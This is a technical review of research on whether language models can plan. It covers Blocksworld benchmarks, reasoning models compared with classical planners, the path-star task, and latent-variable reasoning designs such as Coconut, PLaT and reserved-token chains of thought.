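Researchers in automated planning have built problems of this kind, and programs to solve them, since the early 1970s. Since 2022 they have also given the problems to language models. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of very small problems. By 2026, the best model solved slightly more large problems than the programs that had won the field's international competition. So some language models find plans, but we can't tell from a valid plan how a model found it, and some of the problems that models solve best require little search.

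### A planning problem with three blocks

A planning problem consists of a start state, a set of actions and a goal. The start state and the goal are lists of facts, such as "block A is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which must be true for the action to happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions are true when the plan reaches that action and all the goal's facts are true at the end.

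The best-known planning test is Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves blocks on a table. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
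| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |

Suppose that C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest valid plan has six steps:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A planner can't achieve the two halves of the goal one at a time. If it puts A onto B first, it can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If it puts B onto C first, A is at the bottom of a tower of three. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so a planner can try them all, but five blocks have 501 and ten have about 59 million.

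These tests also check whether a model can take on a new goal at run time, because each problem gives the goal in the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. The model can't succeed by ignoring the goal, since the same start state with a different goal needs a different plan. The goals are narrow, though. Each is a list of facts to make true in a small world whose rules the prompt spells out.

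### PlanBench and disguised names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that tests language models on such problems. Its main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. The prompt explains the rules in ordinary English and gives one solved example, and a program checks the model's plan. InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 34.3%.

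The same group, led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, then disguised the problems by replacing the names of the actions, facts and objects with misleading words or random strings. A rule might be about "attacking" an object, for example, instead of picking up a block. This makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which uses only the preconditions and effects of each action. But *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4's score fell to 4.3% with misleading words and 2% with random strings.

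When GPT-4 was told to write out the state before and after each action, its score rose to only 35.6% on the ordinary problems and 9% on those with misleading words. GPT-3 reached only about 20% on the ordinary problems, even after training on 1,000 solved ones. These results fit LeCun's position because they suggested that the models relied on familiar words and patterns, and that writing out steps helped little.

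In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a large reasoning model (LRM) trained to reason at length in writing before it answers. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, but only 52.8% of the versions with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), it solved 94% of a set of delivery problems and 52% of a disguised version.

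The improvement was mostly limited to small problems. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which need 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 24%, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. The experimenters also made 100 small problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to their goals. The model correctly labelled 27 as impossible but wrote a full plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 small problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

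Valmeekam and colleagues speculated that o1 might run a hidden search over many chains of thought. If so, it would be a system that LeCun no longer counts as a "pure LLM". OpenAI had disclosed too little to settle this. DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer test because its developer published the weights. It is an autoregressive transformer that writes its reasoning as text, without a designed latent variable or a separate search program.

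### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the new reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 among them, failed completely once puzzles became large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the models four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. One was Blocksworld and another involved swapping red and blue checkers. The results for the remaining two attracted the most argument:

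- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded with five disks (31 moves), but the models began to fail at eight (255 moves).
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with just three pairs, which need 11 moves.

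As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they were mostly well below the limit of 64,000 tokens. The models still failed at about the same sizes when the prompt included the solution algorithm and they only had to carry out its steps.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected to the scoring. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people, which makes River Crossing impossible with six or more pairs, but they still gave models zero for failing to solve those puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there. When Lawsen asked four models for a program that prints the moves for Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they did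 very well in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

Lawsen is right about the impossible puzzles, but three pairs can cross in 11 moves, so failing that puzzle still counts as a failure. The output limit does not explain the first failures in the Tower of Hanoi. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and the limit leaves room for 12 disks. He concedes this and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. That could explain unfinished lists, but Shojaee and colleagues also found early errors in the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with ten. The program is weak evidence of planning because it appears in many textbooks.

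The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of LeCun's claim about search because a player who knows the method has only one right move at each point. A model that fails at eight disks has failed to carry out a long routine accurately. River Crossing offers more real choices, and the models did badly on a much shorter problem of that kind. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training. In mid-2025, reasoning models could follow a familiar routine for dozens of steps but might fail on a short, less familiar problem.

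### Comparison with classical planners

In November 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published a harder test in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, since extended to newer models and retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The test used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. One is Blocksworld, and the others involve making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack), painting floor tiles (Floortile), running a lift (Miconic), directing planetary rovers (Rovers), pushing boxes (Sokoban), collecting spanners to tighten nuts (Spanner) and delivering packages (Transport).

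Each domain had 45 newly generated problems. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's main set. The prompt contained the rules and two solved examples from other domains. Each model had one attempt per problem, with no tools or feedback, and a program called VAL checked the plan.

The comparison was with classical planners, programs that search systematically through possible actions. LAMA is the usual yardstick in studies of language models, while DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. Here is how many of the 360 problems each system solved:

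| System | Ordinary names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Disguising the names reduced GPT-4's score almost to zero in 2023, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 problems out of 245. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) but never the other four. Recognising a domain could have let it use what it had learned about that domain in training. But it lost seven problems in the domains it recognised and seven in the others, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

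The models did best in domains with repetitive plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner problems, three times as many as LAMA. Sokoban is a more informative test of search because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the goal unreachable. The classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of the Sokoban problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15, or 14 when the names were disguised. DeepSeek-R1 solved ten with ordinary names but none with disguised ones. Language models can therefore solve some problems where a plausible first step can rule out reaching the goal, but they remain behind classical planners on such problems.

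The language models also use far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on one processor core with 8 gibibytes of memory and typically solved a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of memory on graphics processors. On the disguised problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens of reasoning.

### Long plans and simple recipes

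Newer models have beaten classical planners by wider margins in some domains. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper about planning for robots, GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a hard Blocksworld set, taking about 102 seconds on average. Fast Downward solved 13 of them within its 300-second limit.

This comparison favors the language model because Blocksworld can be solved with a simple recipe, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal's towers from the bottom up. The recipe always works, and in the three-block problem above it gives the shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often uses it in its written reasoning. A general-purpose planner has no such recipe and has to search. As Lawsen notes, a program written specially for Blocksworld can find nearly shortest plans in time proportional to the number of blocks. Finding the shortest plan is much harder in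 general.

LeCun wrote about "optimal" courses of action. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's plans were the shortest possible. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a series of 33 Blocksworld problems in which the towers grew taller and more numerous. The model found the shortest plan for the first 15, which needed up to 422 steps. It failed on a problem with 502 steps, solved one with 536 and failed on everything larger. LAMA solved the first seven, though it had only 60 seconds for each.

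Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as puzzles about moving the nodes of an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 14 of these, including the largest, which took 1,284 steps, but it failed on the smallest, which took 22. Of its 19 invalid plans, 12 had the right number of steps, which suggests that it often had the right approach but made a small mistake.

But these problems needed little search either. No two blocks in the goal started in the same tower, so the model could uncover each one separately, and a short formula gives the length of the best plan. In another series, Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the planner had to coordinate them. Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans for 18 of these 50 problems, but only five plans were as short as possible. Most of the other 13 were about 25% to 35% too long. One would expect this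 from a model that applies a reliable method without comparing many alternatives.

The amount of reasoning supports the same conclusion. When Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the best plan, whether the plan was short or long. If it had searched by trying many orders, the number of tokens would normally have grown much faster than the length of the plan. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model works through the towers one at a time and uses its written reasoning as memory. But they could read only summaries of that reasoning, and they do not rule out that the model repeats a fixed pattern.

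A procedure learned in training resembles the amortised inference in LeCun's design. It can be enough to reach a new goal, but it isn't the search that he said language models lack.

### Proposing plans and checking them

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) generalizes from the early failures to argue that language models cannot plan by themselves but are good at suggesting plans. It proposes that an outside verifier check each suggestion. If the plan is faulty, the verifier reports the error and the model tries again. Because the verifier never accepts an invalid plan, the combined system never outputs one, though it may fail to find a plan at all.

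This works fairly well even with models that plan poorly. By 2024, such systems had reached 82% on part of PlanBench's Blocksworld set and 70% on delivery problems. Flawed plans can also be a useful starting point for a planner that repairs faults. Valmeekam and colleagues found that such a planner needed fewer search steps when it started from a language model's plan than from an empty or random one. They warn against using a person as the checker, since someone who keeps pointing out what is wrong may end up doing the planning.

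The position's claim about ability no longer holds. In the experiments by Corrêa and colleagues, the models solved hundreds of problems at the first attempt without help from VAL, which only scored the plans afterwards. The position's claim about guarantees still holds, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary problems, and a user without a checker could not tell its bad plans from its good ones. Anyone who intends to carry out the plans would still want a verifier. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that adding one to o1 improved its results.

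Kambhampati's design resembles the searches LeCun now accepts, but it uses a verifier instead of a second network to judge the candidates. Successes without a verifier are therefore harder to reconcile with LeCun's position. In DeepSeek-R1, at least, any search must take place in the model's own activations and the text it writes.

### From valid plans to how models find them

The written reasoning contains some signs of search. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every candidate solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before its final answer. The results on moderately hard puzzles are the most relevant here, because the model mostly tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one later. On easy puzzles, it often found the answer early but went on to explore wrong ones. On the hardest, it often settled on an early wrong solution and never recovered. The text may still not show everything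 that led to the answer.

Extended reasoning also seems to help. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without it, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model not trained for long reasoning. Given the same number of tokens, the reasoning models did no better on easy puzzles but clearly better on moderately hard ones. Both kinds failed on the hardest. A step-by-step prompt had done little for GPT-4, so writing out steps was not enough. Training the models to use those steps probably made the difference.

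This agrees with the theory that written steps let a transformer solve problems it could not solve in a single pass. It does not show whether the writing counts as a latent variable, because the plans and scores would be the same under any definition.

A score also cannot show whether the model keeps track of the blocks as it plans. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes two ways to investigate this in models trained on planning problems. One is to ask a model that plans well whether particular actions are valid. The other is to train probes to read facts such as "block A is clear" from its activations.

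DeepSeek-R1 has no designed latent variable, yet it reached 157 different goals that were first given to it in its prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that planning and taking on goals at run time are "essentially impossible" without such a variable, at least for goals as simple as these. But these results can't show whether a latent variable would have helped, because the models tested also differ in size, training data and many other respects. Testing this would require training otherwise similar models with and without one.

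## Training experiments: changed objectives and added latent variables

Several groups have trained small language models with and without latent variables, or changed what an otherwise ordinary model has to predict. They found that ordinary next-token training can fail on a puzzle that needs only one step of foresight, as one might expect from LeCun's argument, but they also found several ways to fix this without a latent variable. Models that reason in latent vectors or special tokens often need far fewer steps than models that reason in words, and a few are more accurate. None of these experiments shows that a model needs a latent variable to reason.

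### The path-star task

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must write the path that ends at a given goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. In this invented example, the start is 7, the goal is 18, and the right answer is 7, 25, 9, 18.

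```
       12 → 4  → 31
     /
   7 — 25 → 9  → 18
     \
       6  → 40 → 2
```

Only the first step requires looking ahead, because only the start has more than one exit. Every other point has exactly one predecessor, so the model can easily find the first step by working back from 18 to 9 to 25, then write the path in reverse.

Teacher forcing makes this solution hard to learn. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, which give away most of the answer:

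| Token to predict | Correct tokens the model sees | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | Work out which of 12, 25 and 6 leads to 18 |
| 9 | 7, 25 | Find 25 in the list and copy the point after it |
| 18 | 7, 25, 9 | Find 9 in the list and copy the point after it |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned to copy, it can learn more only from the first step. Getting that step right requires combining several lookups, and a chain with one wrong lookup does no better than a guess, so training gives no indication that the model is close to the solution. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, the model might have to search through 10⁴ combinations.

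The experimenters trained three models on 200,000 graphs of a given shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Two were transformers and the third used Mamba, a different architecture. These are the results for the largest, GPT-2 Large, which had already trained on ordinary text:

| Number of paths | Points per path, including the start | Chance of guessing the path | Ordinary training | Reversed answers | Teacherless training |
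|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, all three models did no better than guessing, though they had learned the cheat. When the experimenters forced a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, except on the graphs with 20 paths. So the models wrote valid paths but failed to act on the goal that the prompt gave them at run time.

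The models went wrong at the first step, not through errors accumulating over a long answer. When they received the correct first step, their accuracy barely fell, even on paths of 40 points. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no program that checks the output and backtracks can recover a plan the model never learned. That may be true of harder tasks, but here a program could start the model down each path in turn and keep the one that reaches the goal. This would be a simple search of the kind LeCun now accepts, with the language model supplying the candidates.

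Neither of the successful changes in the table adds a latent variable. With reversed answers, the model learns to write the path from the goal to the start, so it never has to choose between exits. Teacherless training replaces the correct preceding tokens with meaningless placeholders, so the model cannot copy them and has to predict the whole path from the prompt. During this training, GPT-2 Large learned to predict the later points correctly before it learned the earlier ones, which suggests that it found the backward solution by itself. To write the first step, it must have computed the rest of the path and kept it in its hidden activations.

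Teacherless training is hard to get working, as *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes. The smaller transformer learned only the easiest graph with it, and Mamba learned none. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models. They suspect, but have not shown, that the same problem affects tasks such as writing a story whose ending depends on an event near the beginning.

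### Repairs that keep next-token prediction

A transformer with enough layers can represent the solution to the path-star task, so the difficulty lies in finding the right weights. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several small changes that let an ordinary transformer learn the task with teacher forcing:

- Hiding some of the correct preceding tokens, or replacing them with random ones, makes copying unreliable.
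- Asking for the path to a random point along the way, instead of always to the end, gives the model shorter versions of the puzzle.
- Mixing graphs with paths of different lengths has a similar effect.
- Training on certain branching trees prepares the model for star-shaped graphs.

Frydenlund thinks these changes work because they break the task into parts. A model that has learned to look back two steps has learned part of what it needs to look back four steps. Some of the changes work even though they still allow the cheat, so preventing it can't be essential. All the changes worked less well, and eventually failed, as the paths became longer or more numerous. The models were tiny, with eight layers, and the graphs had at most five paths.

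Frydenlund also doubts that the task is hard because the model must choose a path. In one experiment, the models had to begin by writing out the first point of every path with that path's endpoint. They learned to identify both kinds of point but usually couldn't match them, although matching only requires following connections, without choosing between alternatives. Only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. If following a chain of connections in a single pass is already too hard for a model, its failure on the path-star task is weak evidence about whether it can search.

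Other researchers have kept the transformer but trained it to predict more than the next token. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) describes a model that takes the text so far and a later passage as input, and learns to predict the token that follows the text so far and the token just before the later passage. It solved star graphs using the same training data as the models it was compared with, and no more computation. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) instead adds the task of predicting the order in which later tokens will appear. The model trained this way was the only one with perfect accuracy on the graph with five paths of length five. Models that predicted four future tokens with separate output layers failed.

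Frydenlund also discusses a 2024 experiment by Yin and colleagues that compared a latent variable with a simpler alternative. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, to turn upcoming tokens into latent planning states, which the language model learned to predict. A simpler version that only had to predict which points were on the path, in any order, did nearly as well and solved the task in most cases. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from making the model predict further ahead, which does not require a latent variable.

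Even ordinary training can succeed if the model memorises the graph in its weights instead of reading it from the prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025) used one fixed star graph per experiment, with up to 50,000 points. They trained the model on the individual connections and on the first step towards three quarters of the endpoints. It then predicted the first step towards the remaining endpoints with up to 100% accuracy, although some paths had ten steps. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone, with the graph in the prompt, its accuracy stayed at chance.

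The memorising model seems to have turned a long chain of lookups into one comparison. Training had given points on the same path similar vectors, so the model could choose as its first point the one whose vector was most like the goal's. When the experimenters kept the vectors at their random starting values, the model failed. The same arrangement emerged when they trained the model only on individual connections, not whole paths. So next-token prediction can produce a useful representation of the graph that nobody designed, though Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why.

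### Random prefixes

The path-star task has one right answer. A latent variable might be more useful when there are many, because the model then has to settle on one before it starts writing. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four small tasks. One is based on riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The model has to write two words that share a link and then the link itself, as in "shoes, spies, sneakers", but with symbols in place of words. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another.

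The simplest method is to choose the link first, as a hidden plan z, and then choose two words that fit it. Suppose there are 100 links with 50 words each. A model that works this way has to learn roughly 100 × 50 = 5,000 facts. With teacher forcing, however, the model sees both words before it predicts the link, so the link is easy to predict and the model never learns to plan it. Instead, it has to learn which second words go with each first word, roughly 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 combinations. The model still learns something from fewer examples, but it needs far more data to learn the task well.

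Writing the link first would also solve this problem without a hidden plan. But no order of tokens helps with the other three tasks. In one, the model has to name three points that are all connected to one another, and none is a natural starting point.

Combining teacherless training with ordinary training raised the scores of Gemma 2B, a model with two billion weights, nearly fivefold on two of the tasks. It also made the model copy less from its training data. Much smaller models improved little or not at all. Diffusion models, which start from a masked sequence and fill it in over several passes, scored up to five times as high as ordinary transformers of similar size.

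The other change added randomness to the input. Nagarajan and colleagues prefixed each training example with a string of random characters unrelated to the example, then gave the model a new random prefix at test time. The model produced varied and valid outputs even when it always chose its most probable token. In several settings this worked better than ordinary random sampling. Gemma produced almost no new valid outputs without a prefix or with a prefix of meaningless "pause" tokens, so the extra computation that a prefix allows can't explain the result.

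The random string works much like an explicit latent variable, because it is set outside the model and changing it changes the output. But it needs no special architecture, since it is just part of the prompt. It is also a poor version of the variable LeCun had in mind, because he wanted the system to infer a value of z that explains what it has observed. Here strings are paired with examples arbitrarily, so nobody can infer the string from an output or choose a string that stands for a particular interpretation.

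Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why meaningless strings help. They suspect that a fixed string lets the model develop one idea, whereas without it the model has to average over many possible ideas each time it predicts a token. They note that in the smaller GPT-2 model, the strings' advantage over ordinary sampling on two tasks depended on a software setting that kept only the 50 most probable tokens. They also note that these random prefixes require special training, and that nobody knows how well they would work on realistic text.

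### Coconut against written reasoning

Coconut, the design that feeds a model's final vector back in as its next input, comes from Hao and colleagues, who introduced it in December 2024. The training starts from worked solutions in ordinary language and has several stages:

1. The model learns to write the whole solution.
2. The trainers replace some of the written steps with vectors, and the model learns to predict the text that remains.
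3. They replace more steps at each later stage, until the model reasons in vectors and writes only the answer.

Nobody tells the model what the vectors should contain. Coconut does well on graph problems but has been less successful on school mathematics.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, trained Coconut, two other latent designs and a model with written reasoning on the same three base models. The first of the other designs, CODI, trains its vectors to match the hidden activations of a model that reasons in words. The second, PLaT, is their own. They tested all four on 1,319 school problems from the benchmark GSM8K. The table gives the chance that a single answer is right and the share of problems for which at least one of 128 answers is right:

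| Base model | Measure | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI | PLaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | One answer | 35.3% | 32.9% | 40.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-2 | 128 answers | 86.3% | 66.2% | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | One answer | 50.0% | 27.5% | 54.6% | 36.2% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 128 answers | 93.2% | 58.1% | 72.4% | 80.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | One answer | 58.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 39.9% |
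| Llama, 3 billion weights | 128 answers | 96.7% | 75.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Coconut scored slightly below written reasoning with GPT-2 but 30 points below it with the largest model. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, who had to lower Coconut's learning rate on one model to keep training stable, so Coconut's inventors might have got better results.

CODI beat written reasoning on single answers with the two smaller models, but the test was not quite fair because the experimenters sampled tokens with considerable randomness. This affects every intermediate step of written reasoning but only the final answer in Coconut and CODI, whose vectors are the same on every attempt. The randomness probably lowers the accuracy of a single written solution. It also helps explain why written reasoning does so well with 128 attempts, since each attempt can try a different method.

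The main advantage of the vectors is speed. With GPT-2, written reasoning took about 26 passes through the model and 350 milliseconds per problem. Coconut took six passes and 101 milliseconds, and its accuracy was only two points lower. CODI also took six passes but needed 240 milliseconds, so the number of passes alone is a poor guide to running time.

### A planner without a search

PLaT separates reasoning from writing. One network, the planner, reads the question and produces a vector, then uses this vector to produce the next one, and so on. A second network, the decoder, turns each vector into up to eight tokens of text. The planner never receives this text. The process normally stops when the decoder has written an answer.

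This is close to LeCun's idea that a machine should plan in an abstract space instead of in words. The decoder has no access to the question or the text it has already written, so each vector has to contain everything the decoder needs for the next eight tokens. But the planner does not compare plans. It always produces the same sequence of vectors for a given question, and answers vary only because the decoder samples its words at random.

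PLaT was less accurate than written reasoning with all three base models, on GSM8K and on three related benchmarks. It beat CODI on GSM8K only when it could make many attempts, which help only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. With the largest model, CODI stayed ahead even after 128 attempts on SVAMP, a test with reworded arithmetic problems. PLaT also has separate weights for its planner and decoder, so it isn't the same size as the ordinary models.

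### Inferring a chain of thought

Coconut, CODI and PLaT all compute their vectors directly from the question. A different approach treats the reasoning z as unknown and tries to infer which reasoning leads to the right answer. As before, x is the question and y the answer, and the probability of y is a sum over all possible chains of thought. Suppose that there are only three ways to reason about a question, A, B and C. The model chooses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and they lead to the right answer with probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. The model's overall chance of being right is 0.07 + 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.30. If someone now reveals the right answer, Bayes' rule divides each term by 0.30 to give the posterior:

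| Way of reasoning | Before the answer is known | After the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Training can then shift the model towards B. This is inference over a latent variable, but it needs the answer, so it is possible only during training or when something else can check the answer. When a user asks a new question, the model has to generate its reasoning from the question alone.

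Real models have far too many possible chains of thought to add up. Variational methods avoid the sum by using an approximate posterior q(z) and training on a quantity that can't exceed the logarithm of the true probability:

log P(y | x) ≥ Σ q(z) log P(y | x, z) − KL(q ‖ P(z | x))

The right side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term is high when q favours reasoning that leads to the right answer. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from what the model would have chosen before seeing the answer. In the example, log 0.30 is about −1.2:

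| Choice of q | First term | Divergence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original probabilities | −1.7 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| The posterior | −0.7 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| B every time | −0.1 | 1.6 | −1.7 |

The bound equals the true value only when q is the posterior, so raising the bound pushes q towards the posterior. The divergence also limits how much information z can carry, a limit LeCun wanted for his latent variables too.

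Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this method to latent reasoning in *ReGuLaR*. At each step, their model computes an average and a spread for the next vector, then draws the vector from a normal distribution with those values. During training, they split a written solution into segments, turn each segment into an image and encode the image as a vector. The divergence term keeps the model's vectors close to these image vectors. They use images because image encoders can compress a lot of text into a few numbers.

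The distribution that ReGuLaR calls its posterior depends only on the question and the earlier vectors, so unlike the three-way example, it doesn't use the answer to infer the reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues also simplify the divergence term by comparing each vector with a whole segment, including the words the model is supposed to predict from that vector. They do this for stability and speed, but it means the training target is no longer strictly a lower bound on the probability of the text.

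The ReGuLaR paper reports that its method clearly outperforms earlier latent methods. The method also surpassed written reasoning in complicated settings where the images included more than text. There, training could give the vectors information that a purely written chain leaves out, so the comparison does not show that latent vectors are a better way to reason with the same information.

### Reserved tokens

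The latent variable can also be a sequence of tokens with no meaning in ordinary language. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, call their version Abstract Chain-of-Thought. In one of their examples, a written solution to a problem about a car journey takes eight steps, while the abstract one consists of 13 tokens with names such as C, AE and BB. The model learns to use these tokens as follows:

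1. The trainers put a sequence of reserved tokens, random at first, between a written solution and the answer. The reserved tokens can draw on the written solution, but the answer can't, so any help from the solution has to pass through the reserved tokens.
2. They remove the written solution. The model generates its own reserved tokens from the question and learns to continue from them to the answer.
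3. They repeat both steps, using the tokens that the model now generates in place of random ones.
4. Finally, the model generates several sequences and answers for each question, another language model scores the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

Ramji and colleagues describe the reserved tokens as a discrete latent variable. They report that their models match the performance of written reasoning on mathematics, instruction following and questions that require several facts, with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. The models are still autoregressive transformers. They also learned from written solutions, so the results don't show that a model could have learned to reason without them.

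*iCLP* (Chen and Niu, 2026) uses special tokens only for the plan. First, a separate language model summarises each step of a worked solution as a short instruction. An autoencoder then compresses the instruction into six tokens from a list of 2,048. Finally, Chen and Niu train a model to write these six tokens before it writes the corresponding step in words. Six tokens can carry at most 66 bits, so the plan has to leave out most of the details.

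Chen and Niu report that this improved average accuracy by more than 10% over the base models on two mathematics tests, while using about 10% fewer tokens than ordinary step-by-step prompting. It also beat their other fine-tuned models, including some trained on plans written in words. The model still reasons in words, but this result suggests that compression itself may help a small model, perhaps because it can use the same plan for many problems.

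### Whether the latent steps carry the reasoning

A correct answer after a series of latent steps does not show that the steps contained the reasoning. Extra tokens give a transformer more computation even if they mean nothing, and Ramji and colleagues cite earlier work in which meaningless pause tokens improved reasoning. To test whether the latent steps contain reasoning, an experimenter could replace them with the same number of fixed tokens and see whether accuracy falls. The experimenter could also copy the latent steps from one question into a run on another and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

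The random prefixes come closest to passing such tests. When a model always picks its most probable token and only the prefix changes, any change in the output must come from the prefix. The comparison with pause tokens also rules out extra computation as the explanation. But a random prefix only selects among possible answers and contains no reasoning.

In Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the model can't use the written solution directly when it produces the answer, but it can use the question. It could therefore work out the answer from the question and use the reserved tokens only as extra computing steps. Ramji and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much information about the written solution can pass through those tokens, but this doesn't show how much actually does. They also find that a few reserved tokens become very common while most stay rare, as with words in a language, and take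 this as a sign that the tokens have acquired meanings. This is weak evidence, because training might favour some tokens for reasons unrelated to meaning.

PLaT's design rules out one of these possibilities, because its decoder never sees the question and the answer has to come through the planner's vectors. But the planner does see the question, so it might compute the answer at the last step and make little use of the earlier vectors, even if the decoder can turn them into a plausible solution. The decoder's text for the intermediate steps never returns to the planner and therefore has no effect on the final answer. Only an intervention on an early vector would show whether the answer depends on that vector.

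### Matched comparisons and the question of necessity

The designs also differ in how they set the latent variable when someone uses the model:

| Design | Latent variable | How it gets its value |
|---|---|---|
| Random prefixes | Random characters | Drawn at random before the model starts |
| Coconut and CODI | Vectors | Computed from the question |
| PLaT | Vectors | Computed from the question; only the text is random |
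| ReGuLaR | Vectors | Drawn at random from a distribution that the model computes |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | Reserved tokens | Chosen one at a time, like words |
| iCLP | Compressed plans | Chosen one at a time, like words |

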